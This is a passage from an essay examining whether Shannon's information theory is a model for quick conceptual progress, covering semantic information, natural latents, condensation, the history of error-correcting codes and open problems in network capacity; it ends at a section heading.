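Shannon's measure gives the number of binary digits a message needs. People usually also want to know what the message means, whether it is true and what they should do about it. The second premise of the argument from Shannon is that his definition removed the confusion about information, but the definition did so only for the number of digits and left these other questions open.

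### Setting meaning aside

Shannon could treat meaning as irrelevant because his problem was to reproduce at one point a message that someone had selected at another. How well a line does this doesn't depend on what the message means.

In an essay published with Shannon's paper in a 1949 book, the mathematician Warren Weaver distinguished three levels of communication problem. The technical problem is how accurately a system can transmit symbols. The semantic problem is how precisely the symbols convey the intended meaning. The effectiveness problem is how much the meaning changes what the receiver does. Shannon's theorems apply directly only to the technical problem. Weaver argued that they also constrain the other two levels, because meaning and influence depend on which symbols get through.

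An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* involves all three levels. In June 1944, the BBC broadcast two lines of a poem by Verlaine as coded signals, one meaning that the invasion of France was near and the other that it would begin at once. By Shannon's measure, each line carried almost one bit, because each answered a yes-or-no question. German intelligence intercepted both lines, knew the code and notified Berlin. The symbols and their meaning reached the high command but did not lead it to alert its army in Normandy.

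Shannon later wrote that different writers had given the word "information" different meanings, several of which would probably prove useful. He thought it unlikely that any single concept would serve every application (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

### Grading the definition

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a way to judge such definitions. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he used the word explication for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that serves a purpose. An explication can't be proved correct, because the old concept is too vague to settle the matter, but it can be better or worse by four criteria:

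- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, though considerable differences are allowed.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern its use.
- Fruitfulness: it allows people to state many general laws or theorems.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three criteria permit.

Carnap's example was the word "fish", which once covered whales in everyday use. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales, because they could say much more about the animals it covers.

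Shannon's definition is weakest in its similarity to the everyday idea of information. As we would ordinarily expect, an answer someone already knows carries no information, an unlikely answer carries more than a likely one, and the amounts in independent messages add up. But other results conflict with ordinary expectations. A "yes" carries one bit whether the question was about a car's headlights or a proposal of marriage, provided "yes" and "no" were equally likely. A monkey hitting letter keys at random produces about twice as much information per letter as an English author, if Shannon's estimate of the redundancy of English is right.

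Mutual information is closer to the everyday meaning of "information", because it measures how much one thing reveals about another. But it doesn't measure whether a message is true. A barometer with its scale printed upside down misleads anyone who trusts the labels, yet it has exactly as much mutual information with the weather as a correct one, because relabelling the readings doesn't change how well they distinguish fair days from stormy ones.

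Shannon's definition is exact, provided that the probabilities are known, but it can give an unhelpful answer when nothing is uncertain. Abram Demski's essay *Condensation* (2025) uses the example of the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress a fixed file of text from Wikipedia. Since everyone knows in advance which file it is, its information content by Shannon's measure is zero. Algorithmic information theory, a separate branch of mathematics, gives a more sensible answer by measuring the length of the shortest program that prints the file. The everyday word "information" therefore covers two different exact concepts.

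Shannon scores highest on fruitfulness, thanks to his coding theorems. The definition is also simple, since the entropy formula fits on one line.

Shannon's definition is an excellent explication by Carnap's standards. Carnap expected explications to replace the concepts they started from, so being narrower than the everyday concept is not in itself a flaw. The definition lets engineers calculate exactly how much capacity a message needs, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what makes a string of marks be about anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who study that question still disagree even about how to phrase the problems. The encyclopedia also reports that Shannon came to regret the popularity of the name "information theory".

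The second premise therefore needs a restriction. Shannon removed the confusion about amounts of information by separating them from meaning, which he could do because his problem did not depend on meaning. But a definition of values probably can't set aside what the agent values.

### The bandwagon

Because Shannon kept the everyday word "information", it was easy to apply his theory to older questions about information, and psychologists were among the first to try. William Hick reported in 1952 that the time people take to react to one of several lamps grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of lamps, as if they were processing bits at a steady rate. In 1956, George Miller reviewed experiments in which people identified tones by pitch. They could reliably tell apart about six, a capacity of about 2.5 bits. Miller concluded that short-term memory is instead limited by the number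 of items, however many bits each contains. People could repeat about nine binary digits, or nine bits, but they could also repeat about five short English words, which are worth about 50 bits at ten bits each.

In 1957, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that a statistical model of which words follow which could not explain grammar. He pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order were about equally unlikely to have occurred in English, yet only the first is grammatical.

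In 1955, Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' professional group on information theory, asked its members whether they should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon replied in a one-page editorial, *The Bandwagon* (1956). He wrote that the theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He warned that its popularity could collapse overnight once people realized that a few exciting words, such as "information" and "entropy", did not solve all their problems.

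Shannon believed that many of the theory's concepts would prove useful in other fields, and he found some results already promising. But he insisted that the core of the theory was a branch of mathematics with a very specific aim, and that a new application required hypotheses and experiments as well as a translation of terms. If a person sometimes acts like an ideal decoder, he wrote, that is an experimental fact, and researchers must test it under many conditions. Miller's review shows why such tests are needed. The same measure described the identification of tones well and the span of memory badly, and no theorem could have predicted which one it would describe well.

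In *The Early Days of Information Theory*, Pierce (1973) recalled that many who first spoke or wrote about the theory did not really understand it because it was so new. He judged most of the papers on information theory through 1950 irrelevant to Shannon's work. His account counts against Altair's claim that the 1948 paper immediately deconfused everyone who read it.

### Information as what a statement rules out

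Carnap wanted an exact theory of semantic information, which Shannon had set aside. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), he and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel measured the information in a statement by the possibilities it excludes. Shannon's probabilities describe how often a source sends a message, whereas they used logical probabilities, which depend only on the language and the weight given to each possible state of the world.

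A language that can describe only whether it is raining and whether it is windy can distinguish four possible states. If each state has a weight of 1/4, a statement that is true in a share m of the states has content 1 − m, the share it excludes. A second measure, −log₂ m, expresses the same idea in bits.

| Statement | States excluded | Content | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining or it is not | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
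| It is raining or windy | 1 of 4 | 1/4 | 0.42 |
| It is raining | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| It is raining and windy | 3 of 4 | 3/4 | 2 |
| It is raining and it is not | 4 of 4 | 1 | infinite |

The first four rows agree with intuition. People learn nothing from a tautology, which is true whatever happens, and they learn more from more specific statements. But the last row, a contradiction, gets the highest score. Changing the weights doesn't fix this, because a contradiction excludes every state under any weighting.

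Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted that a contradiction carries the most information under their definition. It claims so much that it "is too informative to be true". They explained that information in their sense does not imply truth, so a false statement that claims a lot is highly informative.

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, responded in 2004 by requiring information to be true. He assigned each statement a distance d from the actual state of the world. The distance is 0 for a complete and correct description. It rises as a true statement becomes vaguer, reaching 1 for a tautology, and falls as a false statement becomes more inaccurate, reaching −1 for a contradiction. The statement's informativeness is 1 − d², which is zero for both tautologies and contradictions.

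This removes the paradox, but a person can only calculate the score after finding out which state is actual. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure doesn't require knowing this. Philosophers also disagree about whether information has to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several, including James Fetzer, who count meaningful data as information whether it is true or false.

Both theories are exact, and both come closer than Shannon's to what people ordinarily mean by information, but they lacked fruitfulness. Neither had a theorem showing that its measure answers a practical question, as the source coding theorem does for entropy, so people could choose between them only by comparing intuitions about cases such as the contradiction.

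### Information that a system needs to persist

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) proposed that semantic information is the information a system has about its environment that it needs to go on existing. This definition does not involve language, and they wanted it to apply to any physical system. Economists often define useful information as whatever helps someone towards a goal, but the theorist has to supply the goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert objected that such information has meaning for the theorist and not for the system itself.

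They find out what a system needs with a counterfactual test:

1. Divide the world into a system and its environment, and choose a length of time.
2. Choose a measure of how well the system is surviving, which they call its viability. They use the negative of the entropy of the system's state. Only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of an organism's atoms amount to a living organism, so if the entropy is high, the organism is probably not in one of them.
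3. Scramble the relation between system and environment. Each still has the same states as often as before, but the pairing between them is now random, so their mutual information is zero.
4. Let both versions run for the chosen time, and compare the viability of the system with and without scrambling.

Rocks swapped between fields are no more likely to crumble to dust within a year. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cold air is about as likely to last another hour. But a bird that has hidden food in a forest and remembers where will probably starve if it is moved to a different forest. The bird's information about its environment therefore has a high value, while the rocks' and the hurricane's has almost none. The value can also be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it.

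To measure the amount of semantic information, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble only part of the relation between a system and its environment. They merge states of the environment so that the system can no longer distinguish them, and look for the merger that destroys the most mutual information without reducing viability. Suppose an animal has one bit of information about which of two places contains food, and 1,000 bits that make no difference to its survival. Scrambling the 1,000 bits doesn't reduce its viability, but scrambling the bit about food does, so only one of the 1,001 bits is meaningful.

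This definition builds directly on Shannon's quantities and adds causation, which they lack. It also departs from the ordinary idea of meaning, because under it an astronomer's knowledge of a distant galaxy is meaningless unless it affects the astronomer's survival.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also concede that the scientist chooses the measure of viability, which looks much like the outside goal they had criticized. They reply that a measure of viability has to apply to every physical system, and that almost any goal pursued over time requires the agent to survive. The choice of measure still affects the result. Low entropy, for example, is necessary but not sufficient for an organism to stay alive. It also does not distinguish a system that persists from one that turns into something else, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

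### Concepts that two minds must share

Mutual information measures how much two things have in common without identifying what it is. Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell looked for conditions that identify it. Their question was when one mind can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two people, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. They may explain the observations by different latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly. Alice's latent variable, Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

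- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Λ accounts for everything that connects them.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The standard example is a container of gas whose temperature has evened out. Measuring any one region gives the temperature, which satisfies redundancy. Once the temperature is known, the exact positions and speeds of molecules in one region give practically no information about those in a distant region, which satisfies mediation. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

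The main theorem assumes that Bob's latent variable also satisfies mediation. Alice can then guarantee that hers is a function of his, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If hers is natural, it can be calculated from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always agree. Given Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results can always agree only if both are constant. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

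The theorem tolerates small errors. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always has the same majority as the first, and seeing it leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

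Of the attempts to go beyond amounts of information, this result is the most like a coding theorem, because it gives the weakest condition that guarantees translation. But Alice and Bob have to agree on the probabilities and on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂, and they still have to find out which of their words stand for which latent variable.

Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if each observation determines some common quantity with certainty and the observations are independent given that quantity. Even a single binary digit sent over Shannon's noisy line fails this condition. With an 11% error rate, the input and output share half a bit of mutual information, but the output establishes nothing about the input with certainty that was not already certain. No exact natural latent therefore contains that half bit.

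Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) covers many observations at once and allows concepts at several levels of generality. Demski explains it with an information desk whose clerks keep their answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a guest asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The clerks aim to make this pile as small as possible for every set of questions. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, it helps to put the equations in a third notebook tagged for both, so that a guest who asks about both subjects gets them only once. Condensation therefore rewards an organized record, whereas Shannon's codes minimize the length of the whole record and may leave it unreadable until someone decompresses all of it.

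In the theory, the questions are random variables and the notebooks are latent variables. The size of a pile is the sum of its notebooks' entropies, each conditional on the more general notebooks that come with it. By Shannon's bound, the pile for a set of questions cannot be smaller than the joint entropy of their answers. A condensation is perfect if its piles meet this bound for every set of questions. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same variables match, in the sense that a latent variable bundled with all the more general ones above it and the corresponding bundle in the other condensation are functions of each other. He also proved a version for imperfect condensations, in which the match is approximate.

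*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that anyone who has a natural latent can build a condensation from it, with at most twice the error. The agreement between two natural latents then follows as a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. The paper also works through an example with 36 points on a plane, arranged in four clusters that form two groups. A model that generates each point from all the earlier ones can describe the data, but it makes the pile far too large for most subsets of points. A model with variables for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group and the shape common to all clusters does much better, though not perfectly, because a few points do not determine a cluster's centre exactly.

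Demski points out that the bound is less useful than Shannon's, because codes can always get close to the entropy, while some data have no condensation that is even approximately perfect. One example is two fair coin tosses and a third digit that records whether they match. Any two of the digits determine the other, so all three together contain two bits. If each digit has its own notebook, a guest who asks for all three gets three bits, one more than necessary. If the clerk works out the third digit from the notebooks for the two tosses, a guest who asks only for that digit gets two bits when one would do.

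The theory also assumes that guests ask several questions at once and that the clerk must fetch every tagged notebook. Demski finds these assumptions artificial and hard to justify except by their results. Without them, and with storage free, the clerk could compress the answer to each question separately and would gain nothing from shared concepts.

*Research directions in condensation* (2026) calls for less artificial examples than the existing ones, such as observations that are sums of rolls of biased dice. It also describes a case where the variables in two summaries of the same data match more loosely. In a random walk, each step goes up or down by chance, and one can summarize the path by recording its height at a few points, then at points between those, and so on. Two people who choose different points get different variables. Each variable in one summary depends, to a good approximation,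 on a small number of variables in the other, but the variables don't correspond one to one.

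## How soon the theory paid off

The third premise of the argument from Shannon is that his theory brought large benefits quickly. Some came much sooner than others. The 1948 paper immediately gave engineers a target, the best performance any design could reach. Mathematicians took about eight years to turn Shannon's arguments into complete proofs, and engineers took 45 years to build practical codes that come close to the target on a noisy line.

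### Reception and proofs

In 1949, Joseph Doob, a leading American probability theorist, reviewed Shannon's paper for *Mathematical Reviews*. He called the discussion "suggestive throughout, rather than mathematical" and added that "it is not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable." The American Mathematical Society reprinted the review in a 2016 tribute, *Happy Birthday, Claude Shannon*.

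He was right that the proofs had gaps. Khinchin (1956), in *A I Khinchin on Information Theory*, explained that Shannon and his first followers mainly wanted practical results, so they either settled for inconclusive reasoning or restricted the sources and channels they studied to make the proofs easier. Three mathematicians filled most of the gaps, and Khinchin was the last of them.

*The Basic Theorems of Information Theory* (McMillan, 1953) gave the first exact definitions of a source, a channel and a code. Shannon had stated the property of typical sequences for all ergodic sources, but his argument covered only those in which a limited part of the past determines the probabilities of the next symbol. McMillan proved it for all ergodic sources. He also closed some, but not all, of the gaps in the proof of the noisy coding theorem.

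In *A New Basic Theorem of Information Theory*, a physics thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Feinstein (1954) added codewords one at a time instead of averaging over random lists of them. Each new codeword had to have its own set of received strings, and sending it had to produce one of those strings almost always. He showed that this process can't stop until there are nearly as many codewords as the capacity allows. But he worked out every detail only for the simplest case, in which successive symbols are independent and the channel has no memory. Khinchin, who called the path to Shannon's theorems "long and thorny", published a full proof in 1956 for any ergodic source and any channel with a finite memory whose statistics don't change over time.

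Later writers raised further objections to Shannon's proofs. Jacob Wolfowitz, in *The Coding of Messages Subject to Chance Errors*, doubted that random codes are properly codes, and credited Feinstein and Khinchin with proving that a suitable code exists. Affeldt, Hagiwara and Sénizergues, who put the proofs into a form that a computer can check, write that Shannon did not prove the converse even informally. Shannon did show that a sender who exceeds the capacity leaves the receiver uncertain, but he did not work out how many errors this uncertainty implies. Robert Fano did so in the early 1950s.

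None of these repairs overturned Shannon's main results, and engineers used the theory without waiting for them. Ten years after his review, Doob (1959) wrote in *Editorial* that there were still surprisingly few theoretical results. He found it even more extraordinary that work on the theory's foundations seemed to have no effect on its applications.

This history partly supports Altair's view that readers accept a framework like Shannon's because they recognize it as right. Varshney (2004) reports in *Engineering Theory and Mathematics in the Early Development of Information Theory* that Norbert Wiener, Donald MacKay and Dennis Gabor each had a version of information theory, but Shannon's quickly became dominant. This happened before anyone had a complete proof of the noisy coding theorem, so rigour can't explain why readers accepted Shannon's version.

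The definition alone probably didn't win readers over either. Wiener published a formula much like Shannon's in 1948, and Hartley's had been in print for twenty years, but neither man had a coding theorem. Those who worked hardest on the theory's foundations also cared most about that theorem, which Feinstein considered the pinnacle of the theory. Khinchin, who knew the gaps in Shannon's proofs as well as anyone, wrote that information theory had become a mature theory in the first work devoted to it, which is rare for a new discipline. Readers probably accepted the theory for its results, and accepted the results because Shannon's proofs were convincing even though they were incomplete.

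### A target for engineers

Shannon's formula for a line with random noise shows how much power a perfect code would save. Engineers express power ratios in decibels, where 10 decibels is a factor of ten and 3 decibels is about a factor of two. In *Channel Coding*, a history of the subject, Costello and Forney (2006) calculate the savings for a sender who can tolerate one wrong bit in 100,000. Without a code, the sender needs six times as much power (7.8 decibels more) as a perfect code would at the same rate and bandwidth. If bandwidth is unlimited, a perfect code would save a factor of 13 (11.2 decibels).

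Shannon's limit was most useful as a target in deep-space communication, where a spacecraft has little power to spare. The noise there closely matches Shannon's model, bandwidth is plentiful, and the decoder can be a large machine on Earth. An engineer who knew the limit could tell whether a better code was worth looking for.

Some specialists gave up too early, when the best practical decoders saved only about 6 of the possible 11.2 decibels. At a workshop in Florida in 1971, Ned Weldon gave what people remember as the "coding is dead" talk, describing coding theorists as a small, inbred group isolated from reality. Irwin Jacobs stood up in the back row, held up an integrated circuit and said that this was the future of coding. Costello and Forney think both men had a point, because the algebraic codes that dominated the field had reached diminishing returns and electronics would soon make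 other codes practical.

The history of algebraic codes shows that researchers can have a clear target and still pursue a different one. For the first few decades, most coding theorists tried to maximize the minimum distance of a code, which is the smallest number of places in which any two codewords differ. If that number is seven, the receiver can correct any three errors. But Shannon's theorem requires only that failures be rare, and a code can meet this requirement even if a few of its codewords are close together. Some of the codes that eventually came close to his limit had poor minimum distances. The algebraic decoders also read each signal as a definite 0 or 1 before correcting errors, which discards the information about how clear the signal was and raises the signal power needed by 2 to 3 decibels.

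### From a proof to usable codes

Compression was the easier half of the problem. In 1952, David Huffman, then a student at MIT, published a method for finding the best code that encodes one letter at a time. It repeatedly merges the two least likely letters into a group, which it then treats as a single letter. If four letters have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the first merger joins the last two into a group with probability 0.3, the second adds the letter with probability 0.3, and the third adds the most common letter. Each merger adds one digit to the codeword of every letter involved, so the codewords have one, two, three and three digits. Their average length is 1.9 digits, close to the entropy of 1.85 bits. Within four years of Shannon's paper, engineers had a simple and nearly ideal compression method, at least for sources with known letter frequencies.

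Noise was much harder to deal with. Shannon had shown that almost any random list of codewords is good, but such a list has no structure for the sender or the receiver to use. Peter Elias solved the sender's problem in 1955 by proving that linear codes are as good on average as completely random ones. In a linear code, adding two codewords digit by digit, without carrying, always gives another codeword, so the sender can store a small set of codewords and add them to make the rest. For messages of 4,000 bits sent in 10,000 digits, the sender stores 4,000 codewords, or about five megabytes, instead of 2^4000 codewords.

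The receiver still had to find which of the 2^4000 codewords was closest to the received signal. The obvious method, comparing the signal with every codeword, works only for tiny codes. The Mariner spacecraft of 1969 used a code with 64 codewords, each carrying six message bits in 32 digits. It saved 2.2 decibels at an error rate of one bit in 200.

Engineers made progress by giving codes a structure that made them easier to decode. Elias had also invented convolutional codes, in which each transmitted digit depends on a short stretch of recent message bits. In 1967, Andrew Viterbi found an algorithm that decodes them by keeping only the best candidate for each possible state of the encoder, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the message. In 1966, David Forney had proposed combining two short codes, so that the second corrects errors left after the first is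 decoded. He proved that such codes can work at any rate below capacity without the decoding time growing exponentially. NASA's 1977 Voyager mission combined a convolutional code in this way with a Reed-Solomon code, an algebraic code that corrects bursts of errors well.

The table shows how much power each code needs relative to Shannon's limit for that code's rate. The figures for the Hamming and Golay codes follow from the savings that Costello and Forney report. The last row is for an error rate of one bit in a million, and the others are for one in 100,000.

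| Year | Code | Decibels above the limit | Power relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| — | No code | 7.8 | 6 times |
| 1950 | Hamming code, 31 digits | 7.5 | 5.6 times |
| 1949 | Golay code, 23 digits | 7.2 | 5.3 times |
| 1977 | NASA's combined code | 2.5 | 1.8 times |
| 1993 | Turbo code | 0.7 | 1.17 times |
| 2001 | Low-density code, 10 million digits | 0.04 | 1.01 times |

The early codes barely narrowed the gap, but codes could be worthwhile without reaching the limit. In 1980, the compact disc standard adopted Reed-Solomon codes so that players could correct reading errors. A telephone modem standard for 9,600 bits a second followed in 1986. The V.34 standard of 1994 reached 28,800, close to the limit of about 30,000 for the telephone line described earlier.

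A much better method had existed since the early 1960s. Robert Gallager, a student of Elias, had proposed low-density parity-check codes in his doctoral thesis. They use the same kind of check as Hamming's code, but a block has thousands of digits and each check involves only a few of them. The decoder works as follows:

1. From the received signal, estimate the probability that each digit is 1.
2. For each check, use the estimates for all but one of its digits to work out what the remaining digit should be. Do this for each digit in turn.
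3. Combine the evidence about each digit from the signal and from all the checks that include it.
4. Repeat until the digits satisfy every check, or give up after a fixed number of rounds.

The work in each round grows only in proportion to the block length, but it was still too much for the electronics of the 1960s. Codex, a company founded in 1962 partly on Gallager's ideas, never seriously considered building a decoder for these codes. Costello and Forney find the neglect of the codes easy to understand through the 1970s but hard to explain after that. Michael Tanner generalized Gallager's codes in 1981, and researchers largely forgot his paper too.

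In 1993, Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes at a conference in Geneva. Their encoder sends the message along with two sets of check digits. One simple convolutional code produces the first set from the message, and another produces the second set from the same bits in scrambled order. The receiver has a decoder for each set. Each decoder estimates how likely every message bit is to be 1 and passes the other only the information it has added, so that the same evidence isn't counted repeatedly. After several rounds, the two decoders usually arrive at the same message.

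With blocks of 65,536 message bits, this code came within 0.7 decibels of Shannon's limit, and within 0.5 decibels of the limit for signals with only two levels. Decoding it took about as much work as decoding NASA's code. Many specialists assumed the inventors had made a 3-decibel mistake, but other laboratories confirmed the result within a year. Berrou, a professor of circuit design, had come to the problem by trying to build an existing decoder on a chip.

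The success of turbo codes led researchers to rediscover Gallager's codes. They found that these codes work better if some digits take part in many more checks than others. In 2001, Sae-Young Chung and colleagues used this idea to design a code that would work within 0.0045 decibels of the limit if its blocks were infinitely long. In a simulation with blocks of ten million digits, a related code came within 0.04 decibels of the limit.

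For most channels, however, nobody had proved that an efficient code of this kind gets arbitrarily close to capacity. Erdal Arıkan proved this for polar codes in 2009. *Expansion Coding for Channel and Source Coding* (2015) describes his result, which covers channels with two input symbols that noise affects symmetrically. The idea is easiest to see on a line that loses each digit with probability 1/2, where the receiver can tell which digits are missing. To send two bits, the sender transmits their sum (0 if they are equal, 1 if not) and then the second bit. The receiver can work out the first bit only if both digits arrive, so it loses this bit with probability 3/4. Once it knows the first bit, either digit reveals the second, so it loses that one with probability 1/4. The two uses of the line now behave like one worse channel and one better channel with the same total capacity. Repeating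 the step gives loss probabilities of 15/16, 9/16, 7/16 and 1/16. After many repetitions, nearly all the channels are either almost perfect or almost useless, and the share of almost perfect ones equals the capacity of the original line. The sender puts the message on the almost perfect channels and fixed digits on the rest.

In *On the Origin of Polar Coding* (2015), Arıkan writes that he originally wanted to raise the cutoff rate rather than reach capacity. The cutoff rate is a limit below capacity that applied to an older method of decoding. Less than a decade after his proof, the designers of the 5G mobile standard chose polar codes for control messages and low-density codes for data.

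Engineers therefore had useful codes for noisy lines within about 20 years of Shannon's paper, a mass-market product after 32, codes close to the limit after 45 and a general proof for an efficient code after 61. Much of the delay came from slow electronics, which became about a million times faster between 1971 and 2006, but engineers also neglected Gallager's codes. The resulting devices eventually brought very large benefits. People who hope to make AI safe within a few years can take encouragement from how soon Shannon's limits became clear, but the codes and devices took decades to follow.

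### Networks without a formula

The quick success in understanding was also narrower than it looks. Shannon's capacity formula applies to one sender and one receiver. Since the early 1970s, theorists have also known the exact limits when several senders transmit separate messages to one receiver. For most other networks, they have only an upper bound that no code can exceed and a lower, separate bound that some code achieves.

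The smallest example is the relay channel, which Edward van der Meulen introduced in 1971. A third station, the relay, hears the sender and helps the receiver. Thomas Cover and Abbas El Gamal published an upper bound in 1979. *Can Quantum Entanglement Increase the Capacity of a Classical Relay Channel?* (2026) explains the bound as two bottlenecks. The message has to get out of the sender, to the relay and the receiver together, and it has to get into the receiver, from the sender and the relay together. If X and Xᵣ are the signals that the sender and the relay transmit, and Y and Yᵣ are the signals that the receiver and the relay hear, the rate cannot exceed

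max min{ I(X; Y, Yᵣ | Xᵣ), I(X, Xᵣ; Y) },

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the transmitted signals.

The lower bounds come from schemes in which the relay either decodes all or part of the message and passes it on, or sends a compressed version of what it received. *Counterexample to a Proposed Capacity Characterization of the Relay Channel* (Shiu, 2026) lists cases where the lower and upper bounds are equal, such as when the receiver gets only a noisier version of what the relay receives. In other cases the upper bound is too high. Nobody has a capacity formula that covers every relay channel.

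In *The Capacity of the Relay Channel* (September 2026), Ponniah claimed to have found a formula for that capacity. Shiu refuted it the same month with a simple network. The sender transmits two binary digits at a time, one of which reaches the receiver without error. The other reaches only the relay, and noise flips it a quarter of the time. The relay transmits one digit to the receiver with the same error rate. The error-free digit carries one bit, and the route through the relay carries another 0.189 bits if the relay decodes that part of the message before passing it on. The total is 1.189 bits, but Ponniah's formula gives a capacity of at most 1.047. Shiu found the example with help from GPT-6 Astra, an AI model made by OpenAI, and simplified the proofs by hand. He also identified the faulty step. Ponniah had calculated how often the relay sends each compressed signal from the fact that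 the signal was typical, but the relay's code may use some typical signals much more often than others.

Progress on relays usually comes in smaller steps. In *An Improved Upper Bound on the Capacity of the Primitive Diamond Relay Channel*, Gündüz, Liu and Liu (2026) found a tighter upper bound on capacity for some networks with two relays. For the standard model of random noise, the new bound only matches one that others had already found.

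In the interference channel, two senders transmit to two receivers, and each receiver also picks up the other sender's signal. Theorists know the capacity when the interference is strong, because each receiver can then decode the unwanted message and remove it. For weaker interference, the standard method, which Te Sun Han and Kingo Kobayashi published in 1981, splits each message into a part that both receivers decode and a part that the unintended receiver treats as noise. *On the Optimality of Gaussian Code-books* (2025) lists exact results for some cases of weak interference and a result that gives the capacity to within one bit, but these leave the exact capacity unknown in a range of cases.

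*An Information-Theoretic Efficient Capacity Region for Multi-User Interference Channel* (2025) presents a method for many users and describes it as generalizing or surpassing Han and Kobayashi's. Cioffi's *The Gaussian Multiuser Channel Capacity Region* (2026) claims a complete construction for all linear channels with Gaussian noise, including interference channels. If correct, Cioffi's result would settle a problem that has been open for decades, so it needs independent checking, especially after what happened to Ponniah's formula.

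There has been a clearer advance on the broadcast channel, in which one sender has different messages for two receivers. *Second-Order Asymptotics for the Scalar Gaussian Broadcast Channel* (2026) notes that the limits are known when one receiver is stronger than the other, but not in general. In *Sub-optimality of Marton's Inner Bound for the Two-Receiver Broadcast Channel*, Huang, Liu and Liu (2026) proved that the best general method known, which Katalin Marton published in 1979, is not optimal, though many theorists had suspected it was. They found a channel where applying Marton's formula to pairs of transmissions gives more than twice the rate it gives for single ones. The differences they found are only about one part in a million, and earlier researchers had missed them in tests of more than 10,000 random channels. Huang and colleagues used an AI-guided search in which a counterexample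 to one conjecture helped them find a counterexample to the next.

Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, warn that most such AI-assisted results are recent preprints whose proofs may still change. Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification*, list eight groups of them, including the result on Marton's method, which nobody had yet verified with the proof-checking program Lean. The list also includes a new upper bound on the capacity of the deletion channel, which has only one sender and one receiver but also has no known capacity formula. This channel drops some digits without leaving a gap, so the receiver doesn't know which ones are missing.

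## Why it worked: the candidate conditions

If identifiable conditions explain Shannon's success, as the fourth premise requires, the history suggests six candidates:

1. Fixed success criterion: people agreed in advance what a communication system had to do, which was to reproduce a message with few enough errors at a low enough cost.
2. Removable detail: most of what people care about in a message, above all its meaning, made no difference to that task.
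3. Prepared mathematics: probability theory, a logarithmic measure of information and wartime work on coding were ready when Shannon needed them.
4. Large-number regularity: long messages behave so uniformly that a single number describes them.
5. Matching bounds: the best rate that some code can achieve equals the limit that no code can exceed.
6. Cheap tests: anyone could check a proposed code by counting errors, and Shannon worked at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone system that had the problem.

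It is hard to tell from a single success which of these conditions mattered. The best evidence comes from work close to Shannon's that met some of them but not others.

### The task and what it left out

The task came from engineering, not from the theory. At the start of his 1948 paper, Shannon asked only that the receiver reproduce the message "either exactly or approximately". People who disagreed about what information is could still agree on whether a message had arrived.

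The word "approximately" covers voices and pictures, which vary continuously. No line of finite capacity can reproduce them exactly, so Shannon left the user to decide how to measure distortion and how much to accept. One option is to limit the average power of the error. For a source that behaves like random noise, with bandwidth W and power Q, the lowest possible rate is then W log₂(Q/D) bits a second, where D is the permitted error power. With a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz, an error with 1% of the signal's power requires about 20,000 bits a second, and an error with 0.1% requires about 30,000. A listener who only needs to make out the words could manage with far less, and Shannon mentioned a criterion that counts misunderstood words. The theory gives a definite rate for each criterion but doesn't determine which criterion is right, so it can't give a single answer where people have not agreed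 on what counts as success.

Shannon also meant to ignore the physical medium. Rioul (2018), in *This is IT*, quotes a letter of February 1939 to Vannevar Bush, Shannon's mentor at MIT, in which Shannon was already looking for properties common to telephony, radio, television and telegraphy. Hartley had tried the same thing eleven years earlier and discarded too much. Leaving out psychology did no harm, but he also left noise and letter frequencies out of his measure, and the answers to Shannon's questions depend on both. Nobody can tell which details are safe to drop just by looking at a problem. Shannon's theorems justified his choices afterwards by showing that the entropy of a source and the capacity of a line determine whether the line can carry the source's messages reliably, regardless of any other properties of the source or line.

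A fixed criterion doesn't guarantee that we can ignore much of the detail. The rules of chess define winning exactly, but moving one pawn by one square can turn a won position into a lost one, so no short summary of the board reliably gives the result. Shannon's 1950 paper on chess therefore contains a search procedure and rules of thumb for scoring positions, but no formula for who wins.

### What Shannon had to build on

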